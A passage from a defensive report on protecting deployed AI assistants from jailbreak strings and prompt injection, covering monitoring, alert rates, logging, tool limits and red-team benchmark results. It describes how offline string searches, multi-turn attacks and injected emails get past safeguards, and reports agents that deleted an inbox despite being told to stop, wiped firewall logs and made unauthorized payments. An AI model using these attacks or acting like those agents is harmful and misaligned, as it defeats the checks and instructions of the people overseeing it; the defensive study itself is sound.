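where γ is a small margin. This term is zero only when the trapped string has the lower loss by at least γ, so a search drifts towards traps. Another part keeps the loss on trapped strings high enough that they rarely work. A third makes the gradients favour traps. The fourth teaches the model to answer trapped strings with harmless text that contains no refusal, so that software that checks only for refusal phrases stops too early. On two of the three models, every success that AutoDAN reported was false.

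An attacker should end up with either a useless string or a working one that contains a trap, which shows where the string came from. Du and colleagues measure this trace as the share of a prompt's tokens that belong to traps.

The average success rate is below 0.01% in the paper's abstract, but the results table lists it as the fraction 0.01, which is 1%. That figure also counts a successful jailbreak as defended if the string contains a trap. Of the 124 successful jailbreaks, 109 were traceable. If the 124 came from the same 1,500 attempts as the other results, attackers got a prohibited answer 8.3% of the time, still far below the 53% without a defence. A single attack produced 91 of the 109 traceable strings, and only 18 of the 33 strings from the other four attacks were traceable.

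The trace works better for investigating a known attack than for spotting a new one. In these experiments, a single trap token counted as a trace. Du and colleagues suggest a threshold that 80% of ordinary text doesn't exceed, so up to one in five innocent prompts could exceed it.

Only the publisher of the source model can set these traps, because attackers search on a downloaded copy, so the traps must be in the weights before the download. A retailer that hosts an open-weight model can apply the same training to its own copy. In these tests, strings made on the original model stopped working after that training. But the training protects only that copy and doesn't hinder searches on the public one.

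Publishers of open models don't have a strong reason to train traps into them. They would pay for the training and accept some loss of ability, such as Vicuna-13B's fall from 54.6% to 50.4% on a broad knowledge test, while much of the benefit, itself uncertain, would go to other companies. Strings made on a trapped Llama-3-8B worked on closed models 10.7% of the time, down from 15%, but the rate for strings made on Qwen stayed at 10.3%. To trace strings, other companies would need the list of traps, and a widely shared list may leak. In a small test with 25 requests, attackers who knew every trap produced strings with no trace of them, although none of those strings worked. Attackers can also search for strings on older models that have no traps.

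### Attackers who adapt

Most of these success rates come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Defences that stop unadapted attacks often do much less against adapted ones. The n-gram limit, for example, stopped unadapted random-looking strings, but Boreiko and colleagues found that it reduced the average success of two adapted searches only from 28% to 24% and from 89% to 82%.

They answer that a filter is still worth having because it makes attacks take more effort. How much a second filter adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If one classifier misses 5% of attempts, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. A second classifier that also misses 5%, independently of the first, raises the average to 400. If both miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate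 classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Adding a different kind of check therefore makes more sense than adding another of the same kind.

If attackers can't download a defensive layer, they can find out what gets through it only by sending attempts to the defender. Keeping a layer private therefore makes offline search less attractive, even if a patient attacker eventually gets past it.

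### What 5,000 alerts contain

Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. A filter detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of ordinary requests. Each day it produces

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real alerts
- 0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000 false alerts

The filter is right more than 99% of the time, but only about one alert in 530 is a real attack. Attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary requests produces far more alerts than the attacks do. Better detection would barely change that ratio, because catching every attack would add only one real alert every two days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would remove 4,500 alerts a day.

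If the company blocks every flagged request, it turns away about 5,000 legitimate users a day to stop 9 or 10 attacks. That may be right for a service that could help someone build a weapon, but it makes little sense for a shop, where a blocked customer may leave. Having a person review every alert isn't practical either, because at two minutes each, 5,000 alerts take about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people.

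A second automatic check makes the number of alerts manageable. Suppose it catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary requests. About 59 alerts remain, of which 8 or 9 are real attacks, and one person can review them all in two hours. But the two checks together catch 86% of attacks, compared with 95% for the first check alone.

The 1% has to hold for requests that the filter has already flagged, which are harder to judge than average. If a perplexity filter flags a message because it is full of product codes, another test for odd-looking text will probably flag it too. A classifier that judges the model's answer is more likely to clear the message.

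The first check can also be more sensitive when an alert only triggers another check, as in the Anthropic system. At the rates in that system's trial, a million requests would lead to 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If only 10 of the million were attacks, at least 490 of the 500 refused requests would be ordinary ones.

The right response also depends on what the request could do. While the second check runs, the retailer's assistant can keep talking to the customer but hold back the refund. At 400 conversations an hour, with one check per conversation, a 0.5% false-alarm rate means about 48 false alerts a day. An employee could review those in an hour and a half, even without a second check. This calculation treats each alert separately, but several weak alerts can be stronger evidence when a company links them across accounts.

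## Monitoring when the search leaves no trace

A filter checks each message separately, so it treats an attacker's fortieth attempt like the first. Stateful monitoring links requests across time, sessions or accounts. Offline search weakens this defence more than any other, because such monitoring works best while an attacker is still looking for a jailbreak that works.

### Catching a search in progress

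*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) developed the method for image classifiers that customers query over the internet. An attacker without the weights has to find a misleading image by trial and error, repeatedly changing the picture slightly and checking the label that comes back. Thousands of nearly identical images in a row look suspicious, even though each one looks harmless.

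The defender saves each account's recent queries. A small network called an encoder, E, turns every image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. When a new image q arrives, software finds the k saved images closest to it, q₁, …, qₖ, and computes the average distance:

d(q) = (1/k) × [‖E(q) − E(q₁)‖ + … + ‖E(q) − E(qₖ)‖]

If the result is below a threshold, the system reports an attack and can close the account. Chen and colleagues used k = 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

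In tests, one attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to produce a misleading image and set off 288 detections. A second needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. That is about one detection for every 51 queries in both cases, which is almost as early as possible because the detector can't respond until it has 50 saved images. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but the attacker would have had to open hundreds or thousands of accounts. Even when simple image edits disguised the queries, the second attack still set off at least 100 detections on average.

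Chen and colleagues state that their approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", meaning attacks prepared entirely offline. They suggest combining it with a classifier trained against transferred images.

A company that copied the method for a chat assistant may detect attacks too late. At a 2% success rate per string, 35 strings can be enough for an even chance of success, but the detector waits for 50 similar requests. The company could have it wait for fewer requests, but would then need a stricter definition of "similar" to avoid more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that this trade-off limits how many attacks such a detector can catch. Legitimate users of a chat assistant also repeat themselves. For example, a worried customer may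 ask five times in an hour where a parcel is.

### The signals that remain

The table compares an attacker who searches on the target with one who arrives with finished strings.

| Signal at the target | Online search | Strings prepared offline |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs of nearly identical requests | Yes | No |
| Refusals that gradually turn into partial answers | Often | No |
| First use of the string | Yes | Yes |
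| One request with several unrelated strings | Sometimes | Yes, if the first string fails |
| One string with several requests or from several accounts | If the attacker reuses or shares it | If the attacker reuses or shares it |
| An answer the assistant should not give | If the attack works | If the attack works |
| A tool call that doesn't fit the customer or the order | If the attacker wants an action | If the attacker wants an action |

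Offline search removes only the first two signals, but they are the ones most likely to appear before any harm.

Someone who tries several strings usually repeats the request and changes only the string, so software should compare the readable parts of messages. When someone reuses a universal string with different requests, the software should look for shared fragments instead. It can do this by dividing each message into overlapping runs of five tokens. A 20-token string contains 16 such runs, and ordinary text will hardly ever contain any of them. If two unrelated accounts send messages that share several of these runs, both probably got the string from the same source. Changing one token in the middle of the string alters only five runs, so the other 11 still match. The software has to ignore common text such as email footers, which also recur across accounts.

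Linking can also make a weak filter more useful. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary requests and a customer sends ten a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more flags in a day is about 1.5 in 100,000. A service with 100,000 such customers would get about 5,000 false alarms a day if it acted on every flag, but only one or two if it waited for three flags from the same customer. Real errors aren't independent, however. For example, a customer who writes in German may trigger a perplexity filter every time. The three-flag rule also misses an attacker whose first string works.

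*SpecGuard*, published in October 2026, uses explicit rules to link the rounds of a conversation. One rule covers a user who states a harmful aim and, in the next round, asks the model to continue and gets help. The rules don't depend on the model's internals, so a company that buys access to a closed model could use them. They are better suited to gradual persuasion than to jailbreak strings, which may need only one message. Persuasion is still worth monitoring. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told 田渕 (*AIは何度も話しかけると“落ちる” ガードレール突破検証で分かった最も安全なLLM*, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted about 98% of single-message attacks in Cisco's tests but 88.8% of attacks over several turns.

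David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attackers will probably have to "hone their attack", so failed tool calls could reveal it early. Offline search makes early detection harder for a plain chatbot on an open-weight model, because the attacker can practise on a copy. It makes less difference for an assistant with tools. An attacker may have the retailer's model but not its refund software, and may not know which details the software requires, so a string that works perfectly on the model may still lead to several rejected refund calls.

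### One string in the retailer's assistant

Suppose the retailer has moved its assistant to an unmodified open-weight model. A customer copies a universal string from a forum and pastes it after a request for a $50 refund on a parcel that arrived two weeks ago, and the string works on the first try.

| Point | Record to keep | Possible alert | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer sends the message | Exact text, time, account, session and way in | Improbable ending, hidden characters or a match with a known string | Security operations |
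| Software assembles the prompt | Versions of the model, system prompt and filters; source of each added document | A document that changed unexpectedly or keeps appearing in unrelated sessions | Engineers who run the assistant |
| The model answers | Full answer, including any blocked part; filter scores; proposed tool calls | A promise that breaks the refund policy | Team responsible for the assistant's behaviour |
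| The assistant calls the refund tool | Customer, order, amount, permission check and result | A refund for a delivered parcel, or several rejected calls | Payments fraud team |
| The retailer pays or refuses | Payment reference and the name of anyone who approved it | Unusually high refunds per hour, or the same string in other accounts | Incident response team |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request's path more finely, into eight stages, and proposes records and alerts along the way. For the incoming message, it suggests measuring how much the message differs from the service's usual requests. It also suggests measuring the number of tokens per character, because a jumble of rare fragments breaks into more tokens than ordinary prose of the same length. This is a position paper, so a company would have to test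 how many false alarms these measures cause on its own traffic.

Because the retailer hosts the model, it can also examine the model's activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts leave consistent patterns in the activations of several model families. A detector based on these patterns could recognise a jailbreak string the first time someone uses it, though it would make mistakes.

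The most useful alert comes from the refund tool. The courier's record shows that the parcel arrived, and nothing the customer types can change that record, so the payments team can stop the refund without knowing that a jailbreak string was involved.

The retailer could still miss the connection if its logs show only that the assistant issued a refund, because the assistant issues refunds all day. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes this problem with a purchasing agent. An attacker misuses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the agent took every action under its own trusted identity. The retailer should therefore record which customer prompted each tool call and give all five records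 in the table the same request number.

The assistant also shouldn't be able to change those records. In another scenario from the guidance, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to write almost anywhere, so it deletes the logs.

### The cost of keeping prompts

At 400 conversations an hour and 10 kilobytes each, a year of text takes up about 35 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The bigger concern is privacy. Customers type addresses, phone numbers and sometimes medical reasons for returning a product. An internal assistant's logs may contain salary questions, legal advice and complaints about managers. Anyone who steals the logs gets material that might otherwise have disappeared when the conversation ended, and staff who investigate alerts will read some of it.

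Short retention reduces this risk but makes old attacks harder to find. If the retailer deletes prompts after 30 days and learns of a string after 60, it can't tell whether anyone used it in the first month. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the same conflict in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). It calls logs a cost-effective way to find patterns that real-time detectors miss, but says users may not want their conversations kept. For sensitive or classified work, it suggests that strict access controls without detailed monitoring may be more suitable.

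A company can keep different records for different periods. The retailer might keep full conversations for 30 days, flagged ones for a year, and refund records for as long as its accounting requires. It could also keep coded fingerprints of the five-token runs for a year. If it later learned of a jailbreak string, it could fingerprint the string the same way and find which accounts had sent it, even after deleting the text, though it would no longer have the assistant's answers.

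Fingerprints don't make the data anonymous, because someone with access to them could guess a common phrase and check whether a customer had used it. Chen and colleagues saved 256 numbers for each image instead of its 3,072 colour values, partly to protect privacy, but Zhang and colleagues list reconstructing data from such numerical summaries as a threat. A company should restrict access to both kinds of record and delete both on schedule.

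Chang told Help Net Security (*Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*) that an organisation in the early stages of adopting language models doesn't need detailed agent tracing. For example, a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours makes no tool calls to trace.

### Limits that work even if the string does

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the model's output can use every tool the model can call. He thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as NIST does, because prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software, whose decisions don't depend on a model.

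For the retailer, that means the refund tool itself must check on every call who the customer is, whether they placed the order and what the courier recorded. The Australian guidance describes a customer support agent that relies on permissions checked only at start-up. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent still uses the old permissions to reach sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

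The retailer can also require an employee to approve any refund after the first $500 in an hour, which limits automatic losses to $500 an hour, compared with $20,000 without a cap. Honest customers will then wait longer on days when many parcels go missing. The employee should see the order and the courier's record, because a jailbroken assistant could write a convincing summary of a false claim.

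Limits on outbound data protect against leaks. The assistant could send order details only to the email address on the order, show images only from the retailer's own site, and retrieve only a few records per conversation, which is enough for someone asking about one parcel.

Separating untrusted content protects the support inbox. David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't issue refunds, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. If the retailer wants to accept refund requests by email, a model without tools can read each message and fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list, which ordinary software then checks. A string in the email might still make the model choose the wrong reason, but the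 string can't reach the refund system through a field that accepts only order numbers.

Chang gives a real example of the harm weak limits can cause. Attackers abused Meta's AI support bot to take over valuable Instagram accounts and made more than $1 million. According to Chang, they misused the powers of the support service around the model, without compromising the model itself.

She also describes an agent that misunderstood its user, deleted an entire email inbox, and kept going even after the user told it to stop. The retailer therefore needs a way to disable the refund tool directly, because a message telling the assistant to stop may not work.

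The Australian guidance goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already exceed that limit by connecting assistants to email and internal databases. In a 2026 Cisco report summarised by Help Net Security, only 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy.

### After someone finds a working string

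If the payments team spots the refund for the delivered parcel and finds strange text in the conversation, the retailer should first lower the refund cap or switch off the tool. Either change can take effect before anyone understands the attack.

Investigators need the message exactly as the software received it. Copying it into an email or support ticket can remove hidden characters or change quotation marks, and the altered string may no longer work. They should save the whole conversation and record which versions of the model, system prompt and filters were in use. Few people should have access to these records, because anyone who reads the string can use it.

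Searching past logs for the exact string, and then for parts of it, can show when it first appeared and which other refunds to review. If the string worked the first time in several unrelated accounts, someone probably tested it elsewhere and shared it. The search should cover incoming emails and stored documents as well as the chat field.

The retailer can test the string on a separate copy of the assistant whose refund tool moves no money. It needs to know whether the string works with other requests and whether small changes disable it. It should run each test several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. If small changes don't disable the string, a blocklist entry won't be enough and the retailer will need to update its classifier.

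In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much a defender can learn from a few observed attacks. They used six types of jailbreak, including Crescendo, encoded requests, and long prompts full of examples in which a model complies. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with a safety classifier that screened inputs. For each type of attack, a language model used the observed examples to write 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers built five defences from the examples and imitations, then tested each on new attacks of the same type and on unseen variants, such as Morse code in place of a simple letter-shifting cipher.

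The best defence was to train the input classifier further on these attacks and on ordinary requests. With one real example of each attack type, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types more than 240-fold, and of the altered versions more than 15-fold. Another defence, which used text-matching patterns written by a language model, also cut the success rate of familiar attack types more than 15-fold but did much worse on the altered versions.

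Without the imitations, the retrained classifier still let through an average of 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when it had 1,000 imitations per type. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep refusals near their original level.

These results support keeping good records of the first successful attack, but they may not apply to appended strings, because none of the six types used a string from an automated token search. A language model can easily imitate the plot of a role-play, but its imitation of a jumbled string may not work as a jailbreak. A defender might need a search or a trained generator to produce realistic variants. Peng and colleagues also assume that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. That is reasonable when the log contains a harmful answer, but a jailbreak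 is harder to recognise when its only result is a refund that looks normal.

A team that learns from the first successful attack also has to accept the damage that attack does. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be adequate where a single answer can cause serious harm. Rapid response suits the retailer better, since one wrong refund costs $50.

### What the provider sees and what the company sees

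If the retailer buys access to a closed model, neither the retailer nor the provider sees the whole attack. Suppose someone tries a new string once at each of 200 companies that use the same model. Each company sees one strange message, but the provider could see all 200. If the string gets the model to refund a delivered parcel, the retailer has the courier's record of the delivery, while the provider sees only an ordinary request to call a refund tool.

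| Task | Model provider | Deploying company |
|---|---|---|
| Linking requests | Across customers of its service | Across its own users, sessions and ways in |
| Detecting jailbreaks | Classifiers and probes on the model's activations | Filters on inputs and answers, plus checks against business records |
| Limiting damage | Restrictions on who can use which capabilities | Tool permissions, approvals, spending caps and limits on outbound data |
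| Responding | Updating the model or its classifiers and warning other customers | Stopping the action, preserving evidence and helping affected people |

The provider may see less than the table suggests, because all the retailer's customers may appear to it as one account. One person trying 40 strings can then look the same as 40 people trying one each. The retailer can help by sending a coded identifier for each customer, without a name or email address.

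The retailer also needs to know what the provider will do with the text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised Microsoft employees review some content that automated checks flag in the Azure OpenAI Service. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* advises buyers to ask what data a supplier stores and for how long, whether they can opt out, what logs of prompts and tool actions they can get, and what help the supplier gives after an incident. It should ask before it signs, because it may not be able to recover logs that the supplier never kept.

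Companies should report working strings to the provider, but can't assume the provider will fix every one. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Fraud without malware or another cyber element is outside the scope of the model's cyber classifiers, though other safeguards may cover it. Anthropic also says it doesn't intend to prevent prompts that reveal Claude's system prompt, so a retailer that put a secret discount code there would have to keep the code from leaking itself.

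There is still little detailed official guidance on how to divide this work. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's general security controls to AI. NIST renamed the project after a US executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The agency plans separate guidance for language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, but by 20 October 2026 it had listed a draft outline only for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify.

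If the retailer hosts an open-weight model itself, no provider watches the traffic or updates the classifiers. The retailer has to do that work as well as its own, and it can see only the attacks on its own assistant.

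## Measuring exposure and rating severity

A retailer has to attack its own assistant to measure its exposure, because published attack success rates come from tests on other systems and often cover other kinds of harm. It then has to decide how much a successful attack would matter, since an attack that works once in a thousand attempts may be more serious than one that works half the time.

### What a test has to state

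A 10% attack success rate means little without five other facts. The table lists them, with an example of each for the retailer's refund assistant.

| The test must state | Example |
|---|---|
| The full system tested | Model version and settings, system prompt, filters, and a refund tool that moves no money |
| The attempts allowed | 300 different strings, one message each, no follow-up |
| The judge | Software that checks whether the tool refunded a delivered parcel |
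| The harm category | Unjustified refunds, with leaks of customer addresses tested separately |
| The result without the attack | The same requests with nothing appended |

The number of turns in a conversation is part of the attempts allowed. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave unsafe answers about a third of the time in the first turn. By the fourth turn, their rates differed 19-fold. The results also depend on the attacking model. As the attacker, Claude Sonnet refused to attack in 8% of second turns and 54% of fourth turns. Test results should include these refusals, because otherwise a target can look safe only because the attacker refused to attack.

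It's easy to judge whether an attack obtained a refund because the tool either issued one or didn't. Text is harder to judge, and when successful attacks are rare, many of the successes an automatic judge reports may be false, just as many of a filter's alerts may be false when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the judge flags all 10 plus 2% of the failures, about 20 of its 30 reported successes are false, so a person should read all 30.

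Comparing results with and without the attack shows how much the attack adds. MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, calls the difference between a model's normal safety score and its score under attack the Resilience Gap. It found that all 39 models it tested scored worse under attack. Testing without the attack may also show the retailer that its assistant already refunds delivered parcels when customers ask politely, a simpler problem that a better jailbreak filter wouldn't fix.

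An average over many attack techniques can hide that one of them accounts for most of the successes. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make unauthorized payments. At three of its levels, where the model was the only defense, single messages caused 10 forbidden transfers in about 36,600 attempts, and multi-turn attacks caused 130 in about 34,900. Most of that difference came from one category, in which attackers used forged receipts. It accounted for 112 of the 130 transfers. Without it, single messages caused 9 transfers and multi-turn attacks caused 18.

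The team also has to decide how many attempts are enough. If a test of n independent attempts finds no success, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes 300 failed attempts. The attempts must also use different strings, because appending one string to 300 requests tests only that string and provides almost no evidence about the next one someone posts online.

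### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested the safeguards of four leading closed models in July 2026. The team built its attacks from 67 known techniques, such as personas, encodings and invented conversation histories (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Software assembled 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

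The targets were 360 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, 72 in each of five domains. After two quick screens removed weak attacks, Timm and colleagues tested the rest on all 72 requests in a domain. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of those requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
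|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, yet on Grok 4.5, 77% of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random attacks.

The $58 is the total cost of the random search, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks one by one, drops the weak ones after eight requests, and stops at the first that passes a test on about 100 requests. That cost was $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Biology is the exception, because the random search found no universal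 jailbreak there on either model. All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

FAR.AI's full report doesn't support the claim in its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. An attack needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and none of the attacks on Grok 4.5, including the expert's, was universal in biology.

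None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, but up to about 0.3% of all such combinations could still work. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 or more universal jailbreaks could remain undiscovered. The $14,000 figure comes from the same calculation. It is a lower limit, and a larger test with no successes would have raised it.

The automatic judge's errors probably make the other counts too low. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judge had marked 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 55, just above the required 54. Hundreds of attacks did reach 54, so the judge must be more accurate on some of them, but others may have fallen short because of its errors.

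The test leaves out strings made offline. Timm and colleagues excluded every method that searches repeatedly for a working prompt, such as the gradient search by Zou and colleagues, because they considered it too much computation to run these searches for so many attacks and requests. But testing a finished string takes no more computation than testing any other fixed prompt, so future editions could include ready-made strings without running the searches.

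FAR.AI's test shows that the choice of model can change an attacker's costs more than a hundredfold. The attacks were fixed in advance, as an offline attacker's would be, so a model that fails the test is exposed to people who prepare elsewhere and never adapt to its answers. A good result is less informative for the retailer, because FAR.AI sent requests directly to the vendors' services, with no tools connected, and asked about weapons instead of refunds.

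Strong safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In a separate run without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's service blocked every harmful request before the model wrote anything. This shows how well the outer filters detected these requests, but not whether the model would have refused them. Anthropic says it set these filters more cautiously for Fable 5 than for earlier models and expects them to block some harmless cyber requests. They are also meant to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. A security team that wants to use the model for that work should test ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

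### Cisco's longer conversations

A universal string may need only one message, but most attackers can keep talking to the chatbot. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Cisco's researchers used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations. The multi-turn attacks included role-play, gradual escalation, and splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

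SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 2.74% with single prompts and 24.68% with multi-turn attacks, while Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 18.10% and 73.35%. Rates for Anthropic's models were in the low single digits with single prompts and reached 11% to 16% with multi-turn attacks.

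The three Amazon models did better in conversation than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8%, despite a relatively high single-prompt rate. If the multi-turn test had only given attackers extra chances after the same opening message, no model should have improved. The two tests must therefore differ in their attacks or requests as well as in length, so the gap between them doesn't measure persistence alone.

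*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) also found the same reshuffling among open models. None of 100 single-turn attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, but 75.7% of attacks that split the request over four turns did, even with a monitor watching the conversation. For OLMo-3.1, the success rate rose from zero to only 5%. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have rated the two models as equally safe.

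In Cisco's test, Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn rate of 88.3% with its reasoning mode off, and turning reasoning on cut this by more than 40 percentage points. Results measured with reasoning on may therefore not apply to a company that switches it off to save money or time, and that company has to test the model again.

Cisco's results are of little use for measuring exposure to offline strings, because the multi-turn attacks depend on the model's previous reply and the published figures do not separate computed strings from other single prompts. A buyer should therefore ask for both single-prompt and multi-turn results, broken down by technique. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were the most common types of content in the single-prompt failures, so the retailer should also ask which failures would matter in its shop.

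Cisco, which sells AI security products, advises companies to hold back a new version if the attack success rate rises by more than three percentage points in any of the three weakest techniques or content types. That rule needs large samples. If the true rate is 10% and a team runs 100 attacks on each version, the measured difference will typically vary by about four points through chance alone. With 1,000 attacks on each, that falls to 1.3 points, and a three-point rise starts to be evidence of a real change.

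### Fifteen attempts at prompt injection

Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, opened its public record of safety tests on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often prompt injections succeed against AI agents. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

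The words "within 15 attacks" are essential to reading these numbers. If each attack had the same independent chance p of working, the reported rate R would be

R = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

On that assumption, 94.3% corresponds to about 17% per attack, and 2.3% to about 0.16%. These conversions are rough because real attacks differ in strength, but they show how easily someone could misread the table. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of a break within one attempt on its chemical-weapons test. Over 15 independent attempts, that would be about 59%. The 5.7% and the 2.3% appear on the same site but can't be compared directly.

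The published rates don't separate strings made offline from other injections. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This also stops outsiders from counting how many attacks contained computed text. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder who also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions.

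This test is more relevant to the retailer's support inbox than to its chat field, because it concerns text from strangers. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate in these tests, so if the retailer hosted one to save money, it would have to rely more on the limits in its refund software.

Gray Swan also sells testing to AI developers, but it says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings (Gray Swan, 2026). It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model still came last on prompt injection.

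Public rankings go out of date quickly. By December, the tracker covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4, all successors to models that FAR.AI had tested in July. A buyer should check which model version was tested before using any of these results.

### Testing for the strings themselves

None of the three measurements shows how the retailer's assistant would respond to a string found on an open model. To test this, the retailer can send the same set of prohibited requests in four forms: alone, with published strings that researchers made on open models, with random text of the same length, and with a handwritten jailbreak. If the random text works as often as the strings, the assistant is reacting to any added text, and the search that produced the strings added nothing. Comparing the strings with the handwritten jailbreak shows whether strings are the retailer's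 main problem or a minor one.

The team should run the test both with and without its filters. If strings succeed only without the filters, the retailer depends entirely on the filters to stop them, and a change of supplier could immediately expose it. The team should also record success on the first attempt separately from success within several attempts.

Published strings are a fair test for a closed model, since an outsider would have little better to start from, but they understate the danger for a self-hosted open model. To test a self-hosted model, the retailer would need a specialist to search for strings on an isolated copy of it and keep the results secret.

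### Two scales for severity

A success rate measures how often an attack works, but not how much harm it does. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* calls the two strikingly similar. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its framework in the meantime.

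| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains over existing tools | Capability gain, with a top score of 4 | Capability gain, scored 0 to 3 |
| Range of tasks unlocked | Breadth: 0 if the jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | Capability scope: 3 if it covers two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment: 3 if a novice can set off an automated attack |
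| Effort needed to get it | Discoverability: full score if public, 0 if it takes months of specialist work or stays confidential | Ease of discovery: 3 if anyone can look it up, 0 if it takes great expense or privileged access |
| Result | Five levels, CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A rating from low to critical |

Both scales add up the four scores, but they treat capability gain differently from the other three. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. In the Forum's framework, gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Anthropic's assessors can raise a total but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix the weakness soon.

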